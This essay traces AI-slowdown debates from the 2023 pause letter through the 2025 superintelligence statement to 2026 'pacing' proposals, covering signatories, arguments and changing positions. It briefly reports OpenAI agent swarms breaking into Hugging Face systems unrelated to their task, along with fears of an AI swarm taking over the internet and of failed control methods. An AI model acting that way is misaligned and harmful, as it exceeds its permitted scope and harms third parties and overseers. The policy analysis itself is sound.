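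Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour span on a Saturday in September 2026. Their new position was to put safety before growth, even if that required sacrifices. This makes it unlikely that the letter permanently discredited the idea of slowing down. It does not show that the letter helped, because by then the companies had much more capable models and a summer of security incidents to worry about. The letter may still have made a slowdown harder to discuss in the intervening three years.

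### Crying wolf

Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2023 that calling for a pause so early would make later alarms less credible. Companies have since trained models with more than 20 times GPT-4's compute, and no catastrophe on the scale some signatories feared has followed. IGP put the objection most bluntly, remarking that humans are still around.

Whether the absence of a catastrophe since the letter counts against the signatories depends on what they predicted. FLI wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, but it gave no date or probability for a catastrophe. It objected that nobody could predict what the next models would do, and Aguirre repeated a year later that their makers did not know what capabilities or risks the next generation would have. The absence of a catastrophe does not show that they could predict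 these things. IGP wrote that FLI had wanted a pause "before runaway AI destroyed humanity", which turns a warning about an unknown risk into a forecast. Even Yudkowsky, who wanted far more than FLI did, had said that GPT-5 would probably not end the world.

A little arithmetic shows how much the quiet years should change anybody's mind. Suppose that one person in 2023 saw a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2026, that another saw no chance at all, and that an observer thought each equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens, the observer should now give the worried person's view a probability of

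0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49 per cent,

which is almost where it started. If the worried person had put the chance at 90 per cent, the same calculation gives

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9 per cent.

Humanity's survival so far is strong evidence against confident predictions of disaster by now, but weak evidence against the view that the risk was too high to accept.

The signatories' choice of GPT-4 as the cutoff is harder to defend. FLI wrote that the time to limit the growth of compute was "now", but the next few generations of models caused no known catastrophe, so a pause in 2023 would have delayed whatever good they did without preventing one. The signatories can reply that the six months were meant for writing rules that would apply to later models. Such rules would have been useful by 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. But this reply is also consistent with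 the view of people like Matthew Barnett, who thought in 2023 that it was too early to stop.

Some signatories also went further than the letter. In September 2023, Tegmark told Albergotti that the latest prediction for AGI was 2026, and cited a forecast from the website Metaculus that superintelligence would follow within a year. He added that he did not know when either would arrive. Superintelligence had not arrived by early December 2026, although the forecast period had another year to run. Advocates who repeat such dates run a much greater risk of raising a false alarm than FLI did with its letter.

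If an extinction warning came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Any such warning that people can look back on has not yet come true, however large the danger was, so it would be unfair to dismiss a new warning just by counting the old ones. But smaller disasters do leave witnesses, so it is reasonable to ask people who expect extinction what lesser harms they expect first.

Aschenbrenner worried that people would stop listening to warnings about AI, but so far most of the public still listens. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 American adults say it is extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. Trump is not persuaded that AI should slow down, but the reason reported is his concern that China would gain an advantage, not that earlier alarms were false.

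## Who signed in October 2025 compared with March 2023

On 22 October 2025, two and a half years after the pause letter, FLI launched a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It is one sentence long and does not mention GPT-4 or a six-month pause. Zvi Mowshowitz signed it after declining to sign the pause letter. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory of 2023, did not sign the new statement.

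### The two texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

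| | Pause letter, 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What FLI wanted to prohibit | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| When it would start | Immediately | No date |
| How long it would last | At least six months | No fixed length |
| What would end it | Unclear: the end of six months, or confidence that powerful systems will have positive effects and manageable risks | Scientific consensus on safety, together with strong public support |

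The pause letter would have forced OpenAI to delay its next large model. The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which nobody had yet built, so a company could have obeyed it and kept selling better chatbots. Zvi pointed out that the statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts the prohibition would hardly affect AI development during that time.

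The starting point is still vague, because no company can be sure in advance which model will be superintelligent. Zvi took the statement to mean that nobody may do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Somebody would have to estimate that chance, and Simeon Campos had complained in 2023 that companies' safety policies contained no such estimates.

The definition of superintelligence also varied. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a version of FLI's launch announcement dated March 2026, defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, described it as technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. Hardin's definition is broader than the statement's because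 it includes a system that beats everyone at only 60 per cent of tasks. Nolan's is narrower than the statement's because it excludes a system that beats any individual at everything but not all of humanity working together.

Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, but the second goes well beyond a safety measure because it would let the public reject a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. The pause letter contained no such condition, although FLI wrote in it that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions.

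One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Perhaps few have, but inventors have rarely warned that their product might cause human extinction. It is less clear how anyone would measure public buy-in. In FLI's poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, announced that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 per cent, which could include people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under modest rules. An AI company could interpret a future poll just as loosely to claim public support.

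### Signing one and not the other

Someone who wanted companies to keep improving ordinary AI but stop short of superintelligence could sign the 2025 statement but not the 2023 letter. This was roughly Zvi's position. He placed the 2025 statement between the pause letter and the extinction statement, because it goes further than making the risk a priority but would not halt work on ordinary AI now.

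Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, explained in *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a post on his blog Continuations, that he had held off signing earlier appeals because he hoped the laboratories would make more progress on alignment and society would prepare. Meanwhile, he had been funding research, including work on consciousness, and he planned to support work on bringing alignment into the first stage of training. He signed this one because, in the month before he wrote the post, it had become clear to him that companies had pushed AI's capabilities far beyond what anyone was prepared for. He wanted to buy time before AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly. He knew his signature would have no immediate effect but thought it would be wrong not to speak up. The post is undated, and he seems to have signed some time after the statement's launch.

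Wenger treated the sentence as another appeal for a pause and promised a second post on how to achieve one. Zvi supported it partly because he did not think it asked for a pause.

Nate Soares of MIRI signed both texts despite reservations. He thought the 2023 letter was too weak. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, he would also have worded the 2025 statement differently, but he wanted to avoid the "narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for quarrels over details between people who nearly agree. Some of the differences were substantial, though. MIRI's draft treaty, published a month after the 2025 statement, would ban training runs using even a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.

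Another signatory wanted FLI to call for a prohibition on AGI as well. The signatory argued that a machine as capable as a person, with no need for sleep, could become superintelligent if its owner added hardware to make it think faster or to run many copies. A prohibition that begins at superintelligence would therefore, in the signatory's view, begin too late. Someone replied that the statement was meant to establish common knowledge of a narrower point, and that there was probably not enough agreement about AGI yet.

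A person could also support only the pause letter. Many of its early signatories worried about jobs, fraud and false information, and someone with those worries might want six months to write rules but have no opinion about superintelligence. The head of an AI company might accept a short pause that applied to every rival but oppose an open-ended ban on the product the company hopes to build.

*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei should sign because each has said something close to "I would slow down if I could". The argument is fairly good, because company heads usually say they cannot slow down while their rivals continue, and a legal prohibition would stop the rivals too. But someone can want a slower race and still reject the statement's second condition, which would let public opinion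 block superintelligence indefinitely.

### Who signed what

The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* and EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* name many of the March 2023 signatories. For 2025, the best evidence is FLI's announcements and what people wrote about their own decisions. "Unconfirmed" in the table means the announcements and news reports did not mention the person, who could still be among the tens of thousands of signatories.

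| Person | Pause letter, 2023 | Statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | Signed | Signed |
| Yuval Noah Harari, historian | Signed | Signed |
| Emad Mostaque, former head of Stability AI | Signed | Signed |
| Nate Soares | Signed | Signed |
| Tristan Harris, Center for Humane Technology | Signed | Signed |
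| Geoffrey Hinton | Not among the prominent signatories | Signed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Declined | Signed |
| Albert Wenger | Held off | Signed, apparently after the launch |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Had not signed by November 2025 |
| Gary Marcus | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Sam Altman | Did not sign, though his name briefly appeared | Had not signed by November 2025 |
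| Demis Hassabis | Declined | Had not signed by November 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | Declined | Had not signed by November 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Holden Karnofsky | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement, is the most important addition. Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI in March 2023, and nobody from the company had signed when the letter came out. Christiano and Karnofsky are the most frustrating gaps. Both wrote in 2023 that they would ideally have paused AI development, so their decisions in 2025 would help show whether the new wording appealed to supporters of responsible scaling.

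The October 2025 statement attracted far more signatures than the pause letter. It had 32,214 when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it soon after the launch, already more than the 31,810 on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page for the pause letter. FLI later counted 134,015, more than four times the pause letter's total. This is weak evidence that support for stopping AI had quadrupled, because the two texts asked for different things and many more people had used AI by 2025. When the total was 71,390, it also included 5,000 signatures from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

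### Staff of the AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that by November 2025, six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. It found no signatories at Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Musk's xAI. The institute's earlier newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, had mentioned researchers from Meta among the signatories, but they may have left the company before the November count.

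Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese developer z.AI, was the exception among company heads. One signature does not reveal much about Chinese companies in general, but it counts against the assumption that Chinese developers would all refuse to discuss a prohibition.

Leo Gao of OpenAI signed, according to *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, a newsletter item in Stephen's Lighthouse. This was unusual because he was publicly asking for a ban on his employer's stated goal. In 2023, three DeepMind researchers had similarly asked their employer to pause. But fifteen signatures from three companies with thousands of employees suggest that either few staff agreed with the statement or few wanted to say so in public.

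A statement's wording may have affected who signed it as much as concern about the danger did. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI said that AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Pachocki and Chen could support tools for a future slowdown without asking anyone to prohibit what their company was trying to build. The nine months of AI progress since October 2025 may also have added to their concern.

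### A wider coalition

When the pause letter came out, Fortune picked out technologists such as Wozniak and Evan Sharp, a co-founder of Pinterest. FLI looked much further afield in 2025:

- **National security:** Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser
- **Religion:** Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim
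- **The political right:** the media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck
- **The political left and centre:** the Democratic congressman Don Beyer and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland
- **Entertainment and public life:** the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Prince Harry and Meghan

In its newsletter, FLI also counted eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress from both parties among the signatories. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

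Tegmark had talked to many of the first signatories and found that their reasons for signing differed widely. He said that Mullen saw losing control of AI as a threat to national security, whether a foreign power or a superintelligence overthrew the government. Bannon and other conservatives feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, which they regarded as socialism. People on the left feared the same dependence because a few technology companies would hold the power. Religious leaders worried about human dignity, and some asked why they should help atheists build a new god.

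The range of signatories makes it harder to dismiss the statement as the concern of a few AI researchers. But they may disagree about when to lift the prohibition. For example, proof that engineers could control superintelligence might satisfy Mullen without helping the workers Bannon is concerned about.

### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He set out his reasons that November in a debate with Tegmark, hosted by Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. His argument ran roughly as follows:

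1. To prohibit superintelligence, a government must define it in law.
2. The definition will probably cover useful systems. Ball imagined a model that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics, writes better code than any human and speeds up AI research. He expected one by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the dangers that worried Tegmark.
3. Researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. They have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a restricted setting.
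4. Because everyone else must obey the ban, the group with permission to do this research has a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments.
5. That monopoly could be dangerous too.

The third step is the strongest, because FLI's first condition is a scientific consensus, which the prohibition might prevent scientists from reaching. FLI did not explain how to distinguish permitted research from forbidden development. The fourth step is weaker, because governments could license several groups, or researchers could learn from less capable systems. Campos added that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without concentrating power in one body.

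The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement as a declaration of values. He argued that people can first establish that they care about a problem and work out specific plans later, and he compared this to the abolition of slavery. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about how governments would enforce a ban and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball accepted that the comparison with slavery made some sense. He said he would have kept quiet if FLI had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The clause about proving safety worried him because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that FLI included the clause as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Ball's preference fits his fear of a licensed monopoly, since a permanent ban gives nobody permission to build. But a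 permanent ban would need worldwide enforcement for longer, so it should worry anyone who mainly fears a global authority.

Kokotajlo signed because he considered the statement "basically common sense", and agreed that it was not a detailed policy. Tegmark said that FLI had left it vague on purpose. He argued that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had settled the legal definitions of "child" and "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

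In the debate, Tegmark proposed a way to avoid defining superintelligence. The law would list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government. Before releasing a powerful system, its developer would have to convince independent experts that the risk of each harm was low enough. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medicines. Ball observed that this was a licensing scheme rather than a ban, and said in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. He was right about that, but the scheme would have the same effect as a ban if no developer could get a licence.

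Ball objected to licensing because he thought officials would use it to block harmless models. He imagined the nine justices of the US Supreme Court voting on whether a new model was likely to take over the world. For a plausible GPT-7, he expected all nine to vote no, and such a vote would not worry him much. But if a panel that included union representatives also considered whether the model would eliminate jobs, it might reject a model that would do a lot of good. Tegmark agreed that signatories had many different worries and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the government.

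That requirement would apply only in the United States, so it does not address Ball's point about global enforcement. Tegmark expected China to act out of self-interest, because its Communist Party would not let a company build something that might overthrow the party. If both governments reasoned this way, neither would need a world authority to restrain it. His evidence was thin. It included a story from Musk, who said he had warned Chinese officials about superintelligence in 2023 and that many of them had looked unhappy.

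The dispute about institutions rested on two very different estimates of risk. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control, without regulation, above 90 per cent. If a ban would remove the whole risk but might lead to an equally bad tyranny, it would be worthwhile on Ball's figure only if the chance of tyranny were below 0.01 per cent, but on Tegmark's even if that chance were as high as 90 per cent.

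Neither estimate has a firm basis. Tegmark relied partly on a paper he wrote with three students, in which one popular method for controlling superintelligence failed 92 per cent of the time in the most optimistic scenario. Other methods might do better. Ball suspected that companies would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have released it either if they had known the drug would cause severe birth defects.

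### Beliefs and signatures

Someone may have signed only one of the two statements because the wording differed, AI had changed or their job had changed. Zvi's explanation concerns the wording, and Wenger's concerns the pace of AI. Musk was running an AI company by October 2025, which gave him a reason not to sign, but his absence alone does not show that this was why or that he had become less worried.

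Signing both texts does not prove that someone's opinion stayed the same either. Bengio, who signed both, could have wanted a short pause in 2023 and something much longer in 2025. The Future of Life Institute warned in 2023 that its explanations of the pause letter did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

Soares and Kokotajlo signed the same one-sentence statement in 2025, but their organisations later proposed different policies. MIRI, Soares's organisation, wants an international halt with no set end. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published a plan for a "verified slowdown", which would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make laboratories more transparent. According to Axios, the project's researchers thought that people could delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

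## Whether the positions of 2023 became lasting camps

Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo signed the same one-sentence statement in 2025 but work for organisations that support different policies, so signatures alone cannot show whether the groups of 2023 survived. A group is a lasting camp if the same people still support the same policy, for the same reasons, in organisations built around it.

The reasons for researchers' positions matter because researchers can come to support a different policy without changing their underlying views. A researcher who thought it was too early to slow down in 2023 might call for a slowdown in 2026 simply because AI has become more dangerous.

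Only the campaign for an indefinite worldwide halt clearly passes this test.

| Position in 2023 | People | Policy by late 2026 | Reasons | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite worldwide halt | Yudkowsky and Soares still argue for it | Much the same, now drafted as a treaty | The same | MIRI, since 2024 |
| Pause of at least six months | Tegmark still led FLI in 2025 | Prohibition on superintelligence | Similar | FLI, which has moved on from its first request |
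| Pause when tests show danger | Karnofsky and Hubinger went on to senior work at Anthropic | Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause | Partly changed | METR, which now reviews companies' safety reports |
| No pause yet | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis still hold senior posts | Slower development without a general pause | Amodei says the models have changed | The AI companies |

### Following the groups of 2023

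The campaign for a halt took a while to become a camp, since MIRI did not make a halt its main goal until January 2024. MIRI's pessimism about alignment and its demand for a global halt have changed little since then, although its draft treaty is milder than the TIME essay.

FLI still believes that companies are racing towards something they cannot control, but it has changed what it asks for. None of the signatories it quoted in September 2023 asked for a second pause, and by March 2026 it was promoting a prohibition on superintelligence. The 2023 letter's threshold, GPT-4, had also become outdated.

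The supporters of responsible scaling are harder to classify. METR still tests models for danger, and the idea of tying a company's precautions to evidence of danger has survived and entered some laws. But responsible scaling was an alternative to the pause letter because it included a promise to stop. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the first company to make that promise, and led the policy rewrite that removed its general commitment to pause.

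### The calls for a slower pace

The heads of the leading laboratories seem to have changed their positions the most, so the 2026 calls for a slowdown are the best test of whether the divisions of 2023 still hold.

On 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). A later version of the letter gives the total as 1,386.

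The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, so they asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not call for a halt, and a government could grant their request without delaying any model.

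Nobody from OpenAI had signed the 2023 pause letter when it came out. This time the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta AI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Dario Amodei with several of his co-founders. Well-known safety researchers such as Jan Leike of Anthropic and Anca Dragan of Google also signed. The number of executives who signed is good evidence that talk of slowing down had become respectable inside the companies, though it makes the letter poor evidence of a staff revolt.

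John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Jaan Tallinn had similarly hoped the 2023 letter would create common knowledge of people's fears. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thought the problem was real but that the measures would work only internationally, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

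Jacob Coxon went much further when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training and the work FLI had wanted to pause. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, in posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). His announcement had 172 million views.

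Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. In 2023 he had hoped that the law would stop a company in this position, but this had not happened.

### Amodei's change of position

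Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It is tempting to conclude that the resignation prompted the essay, but Amodei gave two other reasons:

- **AI was speeding up AI research.** He thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. This process is called recursive self-improvement.
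- **OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.** A swarm of AI agents had broken into systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

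Amodei also said that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought studying them to prevent those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought researchers could learn a great deal about alignment from current models.

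This is a coherent reason for opposing a pause in 2023 and supporting a slowdown in 2026. Nora Belrose made a similar argument in 2023, so Amodei could have thought of it then, but his account would be more convincing if he had given it publicly when he declined to sign. His argument also addresses only part of the pause letter. FLI wanted time for writing shared safety rules and arranging outside audits as well as for research. Companies could have started on the rules and audits with GPT-4, which would have made it easier to introduce the evaluators Amodei now wants.

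Amodei's rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Hassabis had objected to the 2023 letter partly because nobody could monitor a pause, and Amodei's evaluators at least begin to address that problem. Altman and Musk endorsed a general direction in a sentence or two, which is very weak evidence of which laws they would accept.

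### What each proposal would stop

By the autumn, people who favoured very different policies were all talking about "pacing" AI. Amodei had written in September that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

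The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo works, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

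| Proposal | What would stop at once | What would come later |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing | Tools that make a slowdown possible |
| Amodei | Nothing across the industry | A law with safety checks and waits between models |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development | A deal with China, or slow progress if that fails |
| MIRI | Large training runs, once the treaty is in force | Limits on training that tighten as methods improve |

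Lifland and Mowshowitz also agree with Amodei on some policies. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Lifland also thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models, although he expects them to make many contested decisions. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

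FLI's 2023 list of measures already included outside audits, new regulators and legal liability. Except on the pause itself, Amodei's position has therefore come close to much of what the pause letter asked for.

The remaining gap is large. Amodei wants a waiting period during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it considerably longer. Lifland estimated how much this would delay two milestones if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement:

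- Full automation of AI research would come about 2 months later.
- Automation of nearly all white-collar work would come about 3.5 to 5 months later.

These are medians from a forecasting model with a wide range of outcomes, and Lifland calls the assumptions generous. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continued it. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because its researchers would keep working.

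Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, the initial waiting period would provide less than six months, so the agency would have to lengthen it or other limits would have to provide most of the extra time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Even if that meant only three years, a two-month delay would provide about 6 per cent of the time needed.

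They also disagree about how to decide when a company must slow down. Amodei would block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety, much like a responsible scaling policy enforced by law. Lifland would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research. A cap does not require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, though somebody would still have to decide when to lift it.

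The AI Futures Project and MIRI agree more than their slogans suggest. Both want to prevent dangerous AI until people know how to build it safely, and Lifland lists MIRI's draft treaty as one of the deals the United States might seek. If negotiations fail, however, Lifland would let American companies continue, whereas Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it.

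### The quarrel over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, people who all preferred a global pause argued about what to do without one. Scott Alexander started the argument with his essay "Against SURA". SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", was his name for the view that careful companies should stop even if their rivals keep racing, that worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

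Alexander's objection, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, runs roughly like this:

1. A global pause, which he calls Plan A, is the best outcome but probably will not happen.
2. Humanity's chances therefore depend heavily on Plan C, his name for everything that people might do without a global pause.
3. Plan C goes better if the leading companies employ people who take alignment seriously.
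4. Telling those people to quit, and those companies to stop, makes Plan C less likely to work.

Mowshowitz accepted the first two steps but not the conclusion. He thought extreme versions of SURA could do harm, but that reasonable ones would probably help even if a global pause never happened. He also argued that resignations obviously help raise the alarm. Coxon's drew enormous attention, and alignment research lost little when he left because he worked on making models more capable. But nobody can tell how much safety work Anthropic would lose if people like Hubinger followed him.

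Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggested a more limited unilateral pause. One company would stop its frontier training on its own terms and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would invite other companies to join, and would resume training if they did not. This avoids Alexander's worst case, in which a careful company gives up its influence permanently.

Irving argued that a promise to stop only if rivals do is no easier for a company to make than an unconditional one, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals intend. Anthropic's current policy has this problem. One of its two conditions for a delay requires strong evidence about the safety of every competitor with a similar model, and those competitors have little reason to provide it.

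Vitalik, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was much more hostile to Alexander's fallback. In one version of it, the careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to work on safety and release their AI at the last possible moment. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) argued that this is the same thing as a nationalist plan to dominate AI, since in both cases a group that considers itself good races to stay ahead of everyone else. According to Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander replied that his first choice was a mutual pause by everyone, and his second a pause agreed among the most careful companies.

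The reply shows that Alexander and a nationalist want different things, but it does not fully answer the objection. If both attempts at a pause fail, Alexander and the nationalist would give a company similar advice. Simeon Campos made the same complaint in 2023 about the exception that let a developer exceed its own limits when others were more dangerous. The argument has persisted more than the groups have. Alexander and Mowshowitz agree that a global pause would be best, so grouping researchers by preferred policy would put them together.

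### Why people moved or stayed

#### Risk and time

How much risk people saw explains less than one might expect about how soon they wanted to stop. Coxon and Hubinger both thought AI might well kill everyone, but only Coxon left. Karnofsky also saw a serious risk in 2023 but worked on policies that let companies continue.

Beliefs about how quickly research can reduce the risk explain more. Suppose two people both put the risk at 20 per cent if companies go ahead now. One thinks each year of delay would halve it, and the other thinks each year would remove a tenth of what is left. After two years, the optimist expects a risk of

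20 × 0.5² = 5 per cent,

and the pessimist expects

20 × 0.9² ≈ 16 per cent.

The pessimist would have to wait about 13 years to reach 5 per cent. Amodei resembles the optimist, since he thinks a year or two would help greatly and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland resembles the pessimist. Neither has a proven method for aligning superintelligence, so more evidence about today's models may not settle their disagreement soon.

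People also differ in how much they fear that a pause would never end. In her November list of disagreements, Grace thought society was very unlikely to stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compared people with this worry to a burning man who refuses to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. Matthew Barnett had taken the opposite view in 2023, warning that restrictions with no fixed end might delay advanced AI by more than a decade. Grace was describing people around her, so some people who worry about AI evidently still feared stopping for too long.

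#### China

Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he sees the short American lead as a reason not to stop. He wants to keep limits on chip exports while the United States seeks cooperation with China. Lifland does not want to lose to China either, but he thinks the lead is far too short for the years of slowdown he considers necessary. He therefore favors starting negotiations and thinks a deal is probably essential.

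Their disagreement depends largely on whether China's government would accept and keep a deal. The two governments recently set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Sharing incident reports is much easier than inspecting each other's data centres, so the hotline is weak evidence that a slowdown would hold.

#### Employers and money

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The company was preparing to go public, had told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and had made a profit for two consecutive quarters. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but did not think the industry should regulate itself.

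The commercial explanation fits Amodei's policy fairly well. A market leader can accept safety tests and short waits that also bind its rivals, while a general pause would threaten its growth. The explanation fits the timing less well, because Anthropic had an interest in slowing its rivals long before September. Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, and his call for embedded evaluators went further than Anthropic's rivals had to go.

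Musk is a better example of how a job might affect a position. Once he was running an AI company, he did not join the call to prohibit superintelligence but endorsed Amodei's plan, which would let that company keep training models. This is consistent with self-interest, though he may also have changed his mind for the reasons Amodei gave.

Researchers' views also affect where they work. A researcher who comes to think the work is indefensible may resign, as Coxon did, and one who believes careful companies can reduce the danger has a reason to stay. The remaining staff would then look more favourable to continuing the work, even if nobody had changed their mind for money. But this sorting is incomplete, since by November 2025 six Anthropic employees had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

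#### The 2023 quarrel

Many people did not keep to the sides they took in 2023, which suggests that the argument over the pause letter did not itself create the camps. Mowshowitz declined to sign in 2023 but signed in 2025, while Musk did the opposite. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei opposed or avoided endorsing a six-month pause and later endorsed a slower pace.

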